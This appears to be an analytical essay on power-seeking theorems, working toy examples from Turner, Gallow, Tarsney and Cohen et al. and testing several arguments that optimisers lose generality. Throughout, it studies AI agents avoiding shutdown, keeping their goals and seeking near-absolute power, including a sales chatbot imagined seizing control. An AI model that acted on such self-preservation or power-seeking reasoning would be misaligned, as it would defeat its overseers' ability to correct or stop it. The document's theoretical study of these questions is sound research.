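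Suppose a very patient agent knows its rewards, and someone will give it a new, unrelated goal when it reaches the hub. In the draw above, it will then settle at the hub, B or C with equal probability. Its present goal values these at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, an average of 0.5, so it does better by going to A for 0.6. If it could first make B the only place to settle, it would get 0.9, so it would accept losing up to 0.3 in reward per step to remove its later self's other options. An agent may therefore not want its later self to have a choice if someone else will replace its goal, though it does want this if it is still learning what its own goal is.

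*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) showed that a person's preferences can change just because time passes. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t, and can have either 0.6 in two days or 1 in three days. Today these are worth 0.2 and 0.25, so they plan to wait for the larger reward. Two days later, the smaller reward is worth 0.6 and the larger 0.5, so they take the smaller. By today's preferences, they would therefore gain by making the smaller reward unavailable. An agent that discounts by a fixed factor γ per day doesn't have this problem, because it prefers the larger reward on every day if γ is above 0.6 and on none if γ is below 0.6.

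According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to explain the need for commitment as a result of this kind of discounting. The economist Alfred Marshall had already noticed that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, even though keeping a stock at home was cheaper. A person who pays for a smaller menu breaks Kreps's first condition, so uncertainty about future tastes cannot explain their choice.

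Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the theory of conflict, where you close an option because of how it affects someone else. Suppose a rival army is deciding whether to advance. If it stays away, you get 2 and it gets 0. If it advances and you retreat, you both get 1, and if you fight, you both get −1. As long as you can retreat, you will do so if the rival advances, so it advances and you get 1. If you burn the bridge behind you, the rival expects a fight and stays away, and you get 2. This can't happen in the hub example, because nothing there responds to which options the agent has.

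Gallow describes a case in which an agent gives up something she values to avoid learning a fact. Sia, his imaginary superintelligence, wants only paperclips. A perfect predictor has given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one over. She can give up 90 now to stay ignorant of the prediction. Sia judges an act by how good it would be to learn that she had done it. Once she knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip would only leave her with one fewer, so she won't do it, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she stays ignorant, she will hand one over, because doing so is evidence that she was given the 100.

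If Sia assumes that her later self will do what seems best at the time, she gives up the 90 paperclips and ends up with 9. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice. A resolute chooser, who makes a plan and sticks to it, keeps the 90 but hands over the one, and ends up with 99. An agent that could bind its later self would also end up with 99. Arrow and Fisher's result that information is never harmful assumes that nobody has already reacted to how the agent will use the information.

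### More later choices, or less left to chance?

Gallow mainly asks what we can predict about Sia if we know nothing about her desires. He models her desires by randomly drawing a value for each possible outcome, independently, from symmetric distributions with the same mean. Under this assumption, in any single decision between two acts, neither is more likely to be the rational one. With more acts, or a series of choices, he finds three biases.

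One bias favours acts that leave less to chance, because averages are seldom extreme. An agent with γ = 0 is slightly biased against gambles for the same reason. Gallow proves that when desires are normally distributed, Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance.

Another favours acts that lead to more choices later. In his example, Sia sees a new prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes, she cares only about which one she gets, and she must take the last if she reaches it. She waits on the first day unless the first prize is the best of the five, so she waits in four fifths of cases. The same counting favours the hub over A.

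The last bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires, and it arises for much the same reason. If she keeps them, she can choose between outcomes a and b, but if she changes them, she will certainly pick a. Even if she also cares about the change itself, she compares one random value with the better of two others, so she keeps her desires in two thirds of cases. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

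The biases towards more choices and towards less chance can pull against each other. Suppose one route leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, and another to a choice between three gambles. Each gamble has the same number of equally likely outcomes, all different. With normally distributed desires, Sia takes the route with three choices this often:

| Outcomes per gamble | Chance of taking the route with three choices |
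|---|---|
| 1 (no gamble) | 60% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 44% |
| Very many | close to 25% |

With very many outcomes, all three gambles are worth about the average, so she takes the route with the gambles only if both certain outcomes on the other route are below average. She can therefore be more likely to take the route with fewer choices when its outcomes are certain. This can't happen if the other route has only one certain outcome, because the best of several gambles is at least as good as any one of them, and a single gamble beats a single certain outcome half the time.

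The answer also depends on how desires are distributed. When each gamble has two outcomes, normally distributed desires slightly favour the route with three gambles to choose from. If Sia values each outcome at either 0 or 1, with equal probability, the route with two certain outcomes is strictly better in 32% of cases and strictly worse in 25%, and the routes tie in the rest.

Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices does not imply a bias towards survival. He imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time she survives. All else being equal, a resolute Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing.

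In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the power-seeking claim against Gallow. He works with decision trees and allows any set of values over final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options an agent might face. Where it gives no ranking, we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals. He expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have little to gain from any other option.

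## Which features of the environment make the conflict disappear or return?

Even where POWER clearly ranks one move above another, the lower-ranked move can be better for most goals. The strongest example is a one-way chain of five states. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move to the next. The fifth is terminal. Each state's reward is again drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

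A very patient agent cares only about the state where it settles. It moves on from the first state unless that state has the highest of the five rewards, so moving on is optimal in 4/5 of draws. POWER in the first state is the average of the highest of five uniform numbers, which is 5/6. From the second state the agent can reach only four of the five states, so POWER there is 4/5. Moving on therefore lowers POWER, even though it is optimal in most draws.

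| State | Resting places in reach, itself included | POWER | Moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | – |

In the hub example, the majority's first move kept more options than the alternative did. On the street, staying always keeps more options than moving on, yet the majority moves on in the first three states. Patience makes moving on more common. An agent that looks only one step ahead moves on from the first state in half of all draws, because it compares just two rewards.

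### Why the street refutes no theorem

Proposition 6.9 does not favour staying, because the futures open to an agent that stays do not include a copy of the futures open to one that moves on. A policy picks the same action every time it is in a given state, so a policy that stays in the first state stays there forever and has a single visit distribution. The policies that move on have four visit distributions between them.

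The copy also fails in the other direction. Staying puts all the weight on one state, while every route onwards puts some on the first state and the rest elsewhere. Relabelling the states can't turn one pattern into the other, so the proposition doesn't apply to this choice.

Theorem 6.13, the result on larger sets of final states, does apply. The larger set consists of states 2 to 5, and the smaller set contains only state 1. Swapping the labels of states 1 and 2 copies the smaller set into the larger, and together the two sets include every state where the agent can settle. The theorem therefore predicts moving on. In any orbit of five distinct rewards, moving on is better under 96 of the 120 assignments.

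Staying is power-seeking but usually not optimal. It counts as power-seeking because an agent that stays for one step could still go anywhere afterwards. But an agent that knows its rewards has no reason to wait, so it stays only if it intends to stay permanently. If we calculate POWER for one known reward function, the first state has more than the second only in the 24 of 120 assignments where the agent stays. The two states tie in the other 96. The fall in POWER from 5/6 to 4/5 therefore comes entirely from goals for which the agent would stay.

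The street example comes from a forum debate about the paper. A critic proposed it, with the last state representing shutdown, and pointed out that the optimal move differs from the power-seeking move in most of its states. Turner first replied that the example supported him, since most agents that maximise average reward would avoid the last state, and they do so in 4/5 of draws. The critic answered that the question was about a different claim, made in the abstract, that optimal policies tend to seek power. The critic was willing to accept the street as an exception but wanted to know which condition it violated.

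Turner then gave the condition that the two actions must lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and agreed that the paper should state it. In the street example, the sets overlap because an agent that stays where it is can still reach everything ahead. Turner and colleagues now call a choice that meets the condition a "fork in the road".

The critic also complained more broadly that the paper gave no reasonably simple description of the environments it covered and took about 19 non-trivial definitions to state its results. Turner accepted that a cleaner explanation would help, but said he could almost always apply the theorems to the environments he wanted to reason about. In the street example, the theorems predict the correct behaviour, as Turner said, but the critic was right that a reader of the abstract could expect the wrong one.

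### Ways back

If a very patient agent can move along the street in both directions, it still leaves the first state in 4/5 of draws, but it no longer gives up any options by leaving, because it can reach all five places from anywhere. Its POWER is 5/6 in every state.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this in Proposition 5.5. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most the range of possible rewards times (1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

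This follows from a limit on how much POWER an agent can gain in one move. The limit is (1 − γ) times the gap between the new state's POWER and its mean reward, and that gap can't exceed the range of rewards. If the agent can return to the earlier state, the limit applies in both directions.

If returning takes k steps, 1 − γ becomes 1 − γᵏ. For a hundred steps at γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.63, which rules out very little. Whether a move is usefully reversible therefore depends on how long the return takes compared with the agent's planning horizon.

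Suppose we add a way back to the hub from B and from C in the hub example. A very patient agent then has a POWER of 3/4 at the hub, B and C. It still goes to the hub in three quarters of draws, but most of the narrowing disappears. The agent now ends up somewhere it can't leave in only a quarter of draws, those where it chooses A, down from three quarters.

If a patient agent can reverse every move quickly and with certainty, both claims matter little, because no move takes away its options for long. The two claims can conflict only where some moves are hard to undo.

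### Options that are really the same

Counting three resting places through the hub is valid only if each can have its own reward. If no goal distinguishes B from C, they always have the same reward, and a very patient agent compares only three independent rewards: one for A, one for the hub, and one shared by B and C. The agent then favours the hub in 2/3 of draws instead of 3/4, and the hub's POWER also falls from 3/4 to 2/3. Adding more exits with the same reward as B and C would not raise either figure. Filan's example of games that all end on the same blank screen is an extreme case.

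Splitting a state has the opposite effect. Suppose A is m different versions of shutdown, each with its own reward and each one move from the start. The hub's share of draws is then 3/(m + 3). This is 1/2 when m is three and about 23% when m is ten, so most goals favour shutdown when m is greater than three.

In the same series of debates, Turner considered a version of this objection in which Pac-Man's death leads to an astronomical number of distinct "game over" states. He agreed that optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die immediately. But he argued that modellers can't simply invent such states, because the agent's design determines its observations and actions, and the world determines the rest. Another participant replied that choosing this interface of observations and actions is already a modelling decision. The two positions are largely compatible, since someone has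 to choose the interface, but the person making the prediction can't then change it to suit the prediction.

The conclusion can depend on a distinction as fine as whether an agent breaks a vase immediately or later. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase tend not to break it immediately, since that would strictly reduce the available options. The critic objected that any goal favouring an intact vase has a counterpart favouring a broken one, which we get by swapping the reward of each state with that of the same state with the vase broken. Turner answered that he meant only that most agents would not break the vase *immediately*, though many might break it later.

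We can check this in a small version of the environment, where a robot moves forward and either breaks the vase on the way, which puts it in state X permanently, or leaves it alone, which puts it in state I. From state I it can stay or break the vase, which also leads to X. If state X has the higher reward, the robot breaks the vase at once, because visiting state I first would delay that reward by a step. If state I has the higher reward, the robot never breaks the vase. Each case occurs in half of the reward draws. Proposition 6.9 applies here, but its "at least as many" amounts to an even split.

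If breaking the vase later leaves the pieces somewhere else, the result is a separate state Y with its own reward. Leaving the vase alone for now is then optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which approaches 2/3 for a patient robot. Waiting is optimal for a majority of goals only if the two heaps of shards can have different rewards.

The critic extended the argument to a chatbot whose state is the full text of the conversation so far. No two conversations lead to the same state, and every message leaves equally many continuations. If each state has an independent reward drawn from the same distribution, POWER is the same everywhere and no first message is favoured over another. Turner agreed, and concluded that such an agent has no convergent goals. The critic still expected a capable enough chatbot, rewarded for sales, to manipulate customers and seize control. Turner replied that this example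 concerns one particular reward function, which might well have that effect, while the theorems are about what most reward functions favour.

### Goals that depend on a few features

Real goals usually depend on a few observable features, such as a battery's charge, but many permutations of the reward ignore those features. A small change to the hub example shows how much this can matter.

Suppose the start leads directly to two terminal states, A₁ and A₂, as well as to the hub. Three of the five resting places are now the hub itself or states reached through it, so for a very patient agent, going to the hub is optimal under 72 of the 120 assignments of five distinct rewards. But suppose every goal must reward or penalise battery charge, which is 1 at A₁, 2 at the hub, 3 at B, 4 at C and 5 at A₂. An agent rewarded for charge goes to A₂ and one penalised for it goes to A₁, so neither goes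 to the hub, even though going there is optimal for three fifths of the reward assignments in the orbit.

Rearranging the charges reverses the result. If the hub has a charge of 1 and C has 5, with A₁ and A₂ in between, every goal about charge goes through the hub. The number of places each move can lead to matters less here than which places have the extreme values of the features that goals can depend on.

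Making reward depend on features can also strengthen the tendency to favour the side with more options. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can settle in two places on the left or three on the right. If each place has its own independent reward, a very patient agent goes right in 3/5 of reward draws. If reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, and the left offers only a triangle while the right offers a circle and a star, then at least 2/3 of the permutations of the three shapes' reward weights favour the right.

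Turner concluded that the argument works when the relevant permutations turn goals someone might specify into other such goals. It fails if, for example, the left offers only negative amounts of every feature and the right only positive amounts. An agent with all-negative weights goes left, and would still go left however its weights were permuted. Turner has since added a warning to this work that it is a mistake to treat the reward function used in training as a specification of the trained agent's goal.

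*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) replaces the orbit with a smaller set, the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. It assumes the trained agent learns one of these goals, and proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it must choose whether to shut down in a new situation.

The hub example shows how much such a restriction could matter. Suppose training has fixed the rewards of A and the hub at 0.6 and 0.2 but left those of B and C uniformly distributed. A very patient agent goes to the hub if the reward of B or C exceeds 0.6, which has probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If training had fixed A at 0.9, the probability would be only 0.19. So the result depends on which rewards training has fixed and on how the learned goals are distributed over the rest.

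### Why shutdown is the standard case

The theorems apply well to shutdown because so little can happen afterwards. The copy argument requires the futures available after one action to reappear, relabelled, among those available after the other. Most pairs of actions in a complicated world don't match this neatly. But a shut-down agent has only one future, staying where it is, and any other state that the agent can reach and stay in indefinitely provides a copy of that future.

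Shutdown also automatically provides the separation that the one-way street lacked. A shut-down agent can't reach anything that a running agent can still reach, so being shut down now and carrying on lead to separate sets of outcomes.

This is the reasoning behind the Pac-Man example. Turner and colleagues expect similar matches in other structured environments. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, for example, the long-run outcomes divide into three similar subsets, one for each room.

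Randomness can break the similarity between futures that the theorem requires. The critic considered a game in which at least one ghost always moves at random. The ghosts' positions are part of the state, so the state keeps changing while the player is alive but stays fixed once the player is dead. Relabelling states cannot turn a future spread over many states into one concentrated on a single state, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy.

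The tendency may still survive. In the hub example, suppose A is shutdown, and the hub, B and C each have two versions, depending on where a ghost is. A coin toss picks the version at every step. In the long run, an agent that stays in any of these three places earns the average of two independent rewards, while an agent that shuts down earns one reward. With uniform rewards, the very patient agent goes to the hub in 67.5% of draws, down from 75%. If each place has a great many versions, the share falls to about half, because all three averages settle near 1/2.

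With other reward distributions, the share of goals for which staying alive is better can fall much further. Suppose there are still many versions, and each state's reward is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Staying alive then yields about 0.9 per step wherever the agent settles, while shutdown yields a reward of 1 per step in 90% of draws, so shutdown is better for most goals. If the probability of a 1 is 0.1 instead, staying alive yields about 0.1 per step and shutdown usually yields nothing, so staying alive is better for nine goals in ten. The environment is the same in both cases, and each distribution applies equally to every state.

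### When power cannot rank the options

Tarsney shows that this dependence on the goals is unavoidable in general. His agents care only about final outcomes, and he assumes as little as possible about how they value them: every assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as its permutations, no assignment is ruled out in advance, and an agent almost never values all outcomes equally. An agent with tied options picks one at random.

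His proof compares two positions. With four outcomes, for example, the agent in the first position can eliminate any one outcome, which makes the other three equally likely. In the second position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

| Values of the four outcomes | Eliminate the worst | Boost the best |
|---|---|---|
| One worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
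| One worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent and uniform, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Agents in the first row are easy to please and mostly want to avoid the one bad outcome, while those in the second row are hard to please and want a better chance of the one good outcome. The assumptions allow distributions in which nearly every agent is of the first kind, and others in which nearly every agent is of the second. So we can't use any ranking of the two positions to predict which one an agent will probably choose unless we know more about its goals.

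Uniform values don't help either. An agent prefers to eliminate an outcome when the agent's two middle values add up to more than its highest and lowest combined, which happens exactly half the time.

Tarsney does find rankings that work for some pairs of positions. The simplest, inclusion, ranks one position as more powerful than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that is available from the other, and at least one more. He proves that a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position.

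By this measure, staying in the first state of the one-way street gives more power than moving on, provided there is plenty of time left. In his setting the agent also tends to stay. If the first state is best, the agent stays. Otherwise it loses nothing by waiting, so it stays or moves on with equal probability. It therefore stays in 1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5 of cases, compared with only 1/5 when there were rewards at every step. The layout of the street is the same, but the agent now stays in most cases because it no longer loses reward by waiting.

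Inclusion also gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, without any need to match futures. A destroyed agent can no longer affect what happens, so only one distribution over outcomes remains. Tarsney supposes, with some idealisation, that a surviving agent could get the same distribution by doing nothing. The options after survival then include the only option after destruction. The argument holds even if ghosts move at random, but it fails if the agent's goal gives value to shutdown itself, as when A has a reward of its own.

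A stronger relation requires the better position to expand the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money might if it improved the chance of achieving any goal. Almost every agent chooses such a position and will accept a small risk to get it. But Tarsney concedes that inclusion is very demanding, and this relation even more so. Most real choices involve trade-offs, in which each action rules out something that another would have kept possible.

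Near-absolute power is the exception, because the trade-offs almost disappear. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position is better for any goal. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is in nearly as good a position, since small changes in what it can do change expected value only slightly.

How much an agent would risk for such power still depends on what it already has. Suppose absolute power would give the agent its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success exceeds the value the agent can expect without trying. A hard-to-please agent that expects 0.1 should try if the chance is above 10%, while an easy-to-please one that expects 0.95 should try only if it is above 95%. Tarsney thinks the thesis may therefore predict little about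 agents in a world of many powerful parties, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking more is risky. Seeking more power can also mean giving up things they might want, such as a quiet private life.

An agent with absolute power may still give it up. In the first state of the one-way street, the agent can settle in any of the five states with certainty. But when it earns rewards along the way, it leaves that first state on its first move in four draws out of five.

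## Do impossibility results show that an optimiser cannot stay general?

An agent on the one-way street gives up places where it could have settled, but it gets no worse at working out where to go. Some writers claim that optimisation also makes a system lose this ability, and a few offer proofs, but no accepted theorem has that conclusion. The arguments start from different premises and use "general" in different senses. It can mean succeeding in every possible world, being good at every possible task, being able to learn new tasks, or being able to serve new goals.

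### Success in every possible world

The strongest result concerns agents that start out not knowing what kind of world they are in, but are guaranteed to learn to act well in every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, under one assumption about the true world, such an agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

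The guarantee is called *asymptotic optimality*. It concerns the gap, at each moment, between the discounted reward the agent can expect from its own policy and the highest it could expect from any policy in the same position. In the strong version, this gap must shrink to zero, with probability 1, in every world in the class. The weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time.

This demand sounds modest because it compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by doing as well as is still possible there.

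The assumption about the true world is that no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent may get a reward of 1 now and then, but it can't get nearly perfect rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption. Their proof for the strong version then goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick any short course of action, and any kind of situation that keeps coming up. Suppose the agent has tried the course in that situation n times and never tries it again.
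2. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives it a reward of 1 forever once it has tried the course n + 1 times.
3. In that world, the agent falls permanently short of what it could get, which breaks the guarantee. So it must try the course again.
4. The same reasoning applies for every n, so the agent tries the course infinitely often.
5. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 1%.

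The agent escapes destruction only if it stops having opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. They give the example of mental hospitals, where a patient could hurt themselves even with a pen. But the formal condition also covers an agent that nothing could ever have destroyed and one that has made itself completely safe.

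In the hub example, suppose the agent is at the hub, where the reward is 0.9, while B gives 0.2 and C gives 0.4. An optimal agent that knows these rewards stays at the hub. An agent that must satisfy the guarantee can never rule out that one of the exits leads to a reward of 1 forever, so with probability 1 it eventually leaves and is stuck with 0.2 or 0.4. It then counts as asymptotically optimal because it can no longer reach anything better. In the long run, it narrows its options as much as the random agent does.

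Here an agent does lose its options because of a demand for generality. Optimisation may not be the cause, however, because a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, behaves quite differently in an example from the same paper.

One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the change never coming and 1/4 to its having already come, and spreads the rest over later steps. At γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875 per step, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the change is still to come is about 1 in 103. One more attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent has no reason to try again.

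If the change comes at step 200, this agent will keep earning 0.5 per step when it could earn 1, so it lacks the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal over all computable worlds, lacks it too. They think it is reasonable for such an agent to stop exploring.

The dangerous exploration comes from requiring success in every world, including worlds that the agent considers extremely unlikely. The Bayesian agent can stop exploring because it optimises expected reward. The theorem shows that no agent can be guaranteed both to learn every computable world and to avoid its traps. It doesn't show that an optimiser must give up learning, or that it must walk into traps.

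Cohen and colleagues also design an agent, Mentee, without the universal guarantee. It maximises expected reward most of the time and explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Its safety depends on the mentor not doing anything disastrous.

### Competence at every possible task

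No-free-lunch theorems are about learning and search algorithms, not agents in a world with traps. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarises the results he began publishing in the 1990s, which show that all algorithms do equally well on average if every problem is equally likely.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with an example. On each of three mornings, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories and 128 rules for guessing. Every rule is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on none in one history. Each rule is therefore right half the time on average across the 8 histories.

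The average gives each history the same weight, which is like tossing a fair coin each morning to decide whether the oatmeal is tasty. Under that assumption, two tasty breakfasts give you no information about the third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it's unsurprising that no rule learns.

Wolpert doesn't recommend the assumption either. He uses it to compare algorithms, and concludes that an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it is used on. He adds that to justify a particular algorithm, one has to say how the likelihoods of real problems differ and why the algorithm suits them, not just that the problems aren't all equally likely.

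The impossibility theorems are a poor basis for the claim that optimisers lose generality, because they apply equally to every algorithm. Averaged over all problems, a search for the worst value does as well as a search for the best, and specialists, generalists and random guessers all perform the same.

Another version of the theorem doesn't use averages. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, a textbook, proves that for every learning algorithm there is a task with a perfect solution on which the algorithm has, with probability at least 1/10, an error rate of at least 1/10. The task depends on the algorithm, and a different algorithm that always gives the right answers to that task would do it perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't identify a task on which every algorithm does badly.

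Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no learner can be universal if it uses only data. But they point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses for the method to choose from. The same method can serve many problems if someone gives it a different model each time, and learning theory can show that it does well relative to whichever model it gets. Each application therefore has a bias, but the method isn't tied to any one bias.

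### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use no-free-lunch results to argue that general intelligence is the wrong goal for AI research. They restate these results in terms of resources, arguing that a system that concentrates finite energy on a few tasks will beat one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero.

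That is a good objection to being competent at everything at once, but it has much less force against the ability to learn. Suppose a system has 100 units of energy for learning. If it divides them evenly among a million tasks, each gets 0.0001 units. But if it waits to see which tasks it meets, and meets ten, it can spend ten units on each, however many others it might have met. Similarly, an agent at the hub can't be in B and C at the same time, but it can be ready to go to either.

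Goldfeder and colleagues draw this distinction. They sort definitions of general intelligence partly by whether a system must *do* tasks from the outset or *learn* to do them, and the goal they propose is of the second kind. They want a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure success by how fast the system learns new skills. Many people would call such a system general, so the conclusion is partly about what "general" means.

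Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of the argument confused general with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains don't have unlimited time or memory, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. They are right, but the same limits apply to the adaptable system they recommend. They accept that people aren't general in their sense, citing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is excellent by human standards but weak next to a computer.

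Their practical argument is that training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They expect a system that handles both protein folding and laundry folding to do worse than a specialist at each. But they also say training on related tasks can help, and a broad system might match a specialist if it develops specialised parts and routes each task to the right one. That possibility leaves plenty of room for a single general system.

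### A trap that longer planning removes

Truong and Truong make a third kind of argument, based on Pareto traps, where agents get stuck if they refuse any temporary increase in cost. Their model is simple enough to check by hand.

The agent starts at level 0 on a complexity scale from 0 to 5. At each step it can refine, which keeps it at its current level; advance, which takes it up one level; or restructure, which may take it up two. Each action carries two penalties, one for immediate effort and one representing the opportunities lost by staying at a low level.

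| Action at level x | Effort | Lost opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | 0.1 | 1/(x + 1) |
| Advance | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3(5 − x) |
| Restructure | 2.0 | 1.0 + 0.4(5 − x) |

At level 0, the two costs sum to 1.1 for refining, 2.8 for advancing and 5.0 for restructuring. An agent that minimises this sum at each step will refine, end up in the same position, and so keep refining forever.

Refining at the bottom level for all thirty steps of the simulation costs 33. Advancing three times and then refining at level 3 costs 7.5 for the climb and 0.35 for each of the remaining 27 steps, or about 17 in total. An agent that minimised the total cost over all thirty steps would therefore climb. Planning five steps ahead is enough to get the agent off the bottom level, because over five steps refining throughout costs 5.5, while advancing once and then refining costs 5.2.

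The agent stays at level 0 because it looks only one step ahead. Planning further ahead would be enough for it to leave. Truong and Truong nearly say this in an appendix, where they list the conditions under which no traps arise. One condition is that the agent compares complete trajectories without any local restriction.

The model also doesn't fit their definition of a trap. They say that the paths through restructuring dominate every trajectory in the trap, which means these paths can't be worse on either cost. But refining takes the least effort of any action, so the agent that always refines has a total effort of 3, and no other trajectory can match it. The three-step climb has a far lower cost in lost opportunities, 11.85 against 30, but it takes an effort of 5.1, so it doesn't dominate. Which of the two is better depends on how much weight the agent gives to each cost.

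The agent that escapes in their published simulation does not compare trajectories either. It climbs the ladder because it follows a fixed rule written for that purpose: restructure one time in ten, at random, and otherwise explore until level 3 and then exploit.

The model supports only what the hub example already showed, that an agent can get stuck if it searches only nearby trajectories. Many optimisers have this limit, but that is no reason to think that better optimisation makes an agent less able to get out.

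### Must learning a new task erase an old one?

Ibias (2025) makes the most literal version of the claim in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*. The paper offers a proof that any learning method that adjusts weights to reduce an error will suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, the sudden loss of old abilities when a system learns something new. If this were right, such a system could never accumulate skills one after another.

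Forgetting of this kind is common in neural networks, and researchers have spent decades trying to reduce it. The proof meant to show that it is inevitable assumes that if two sets of weights solve two different problems, their outputs differ on *every* input. Nothing supports this assumption, and a system with only two weights is a counterexample.

Suppose the system predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the first task x₂ is always 0 and the right answer is 2x₁, so the system learns w₁ = 2. In the second task x₁ is always 0 and the right answer is 5x₂. The standard training method changes each weight in proportion to its input, so training on the second task moves w₂ to 5 and leaves w₁ alone. The system has learned the second task by changing its weights, and its answers to the first task are the same as before.

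Real networks usually share weights between tasks, so they do forget, but how much depends on the architecture and the training data. Ibias himself describes one approach that avoids the problem by giving each neural-network module a single task, which is the same idea as keeping w₁ and w₂ apart. His formal definition also counts any change in an old answer as catastrophic forgetting, even a correction, although the term originally meant an abrupt and drastic loss.

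### Thermodynamics and the "infinite choice barrier"

Two weaker arguments appeared on internet forums in 2025. The first is that extreme optimisers, such as a machine devoted to making paperclips, would break down for physical reasons before they became dangerous. It describes the complexity of a mind by a number z (or a list of such numbers) that changes at each step according to

next z = αz² − βz + input from outside,

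where α is how efficiently the system turns resources into useful information and β is how fast it produces entropy. The mind is supposed to be sustainable only while α is at least as large as β, and an extreme goal is supposed to push β above α.

In the argument, α is information gained per unit of energy and β is entropy produced per unit of time. These quantities have different units, so it is meaningless to ask which is larger.

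Even if we ignore the units, the threshold doesn't follow from the equation. Take α = 1, β = 2 and no outside input. Starting from z = 4, the next values are 8 and 48, so complexity grows even though β is larger than α. With α = 2 and β = 1, a start at z = 0.5 goes to 0 in one step, even though α is larger. The argument also gives no derivation for its most important step, that β must outgrow α as an extreme optimiser becomes more capable. Its proponent concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure either quantity in an AI system.

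Physics limits how much any machine can compute with a given supply of energy, whatever the computing is for. Planning a paperclip factory needn't take more energy than planning a hospital.

The other argument is that an "infinite choice barrier" makes general intelligence impossible for any algorithm. If an algorithm answers every problem in some infinite space, then for any size of error there would be a problem on which it does at least that badly. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do.

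But a program can easily have a property that no algorithm can check for in general. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it outputs 0 on every input, yet it is trivial to write a program that does. Similarly, even if we can't test arbitrary programs for being nearly optimal everywhere, a program that is nearly optimal everywhere may still exist.

Other steps have similar gaps:

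- The argument describes algorithms as computing endlessly on hard problems, but its own premise is that the algorithm always finishes.
- It treats a finite set of symbols as a finite set of concepts. Physicists described relativity with the same alphabet that their predecessors had used for Newton's mechanics.
- It appeals to probability distributions proportional to x^(−α), with α at most 1, for which entropy is supposed to be undefined. Over an unlimited range, the probabilities in such a distribution don't add up to a finite total, so it isn't a probability distribution in the first place.

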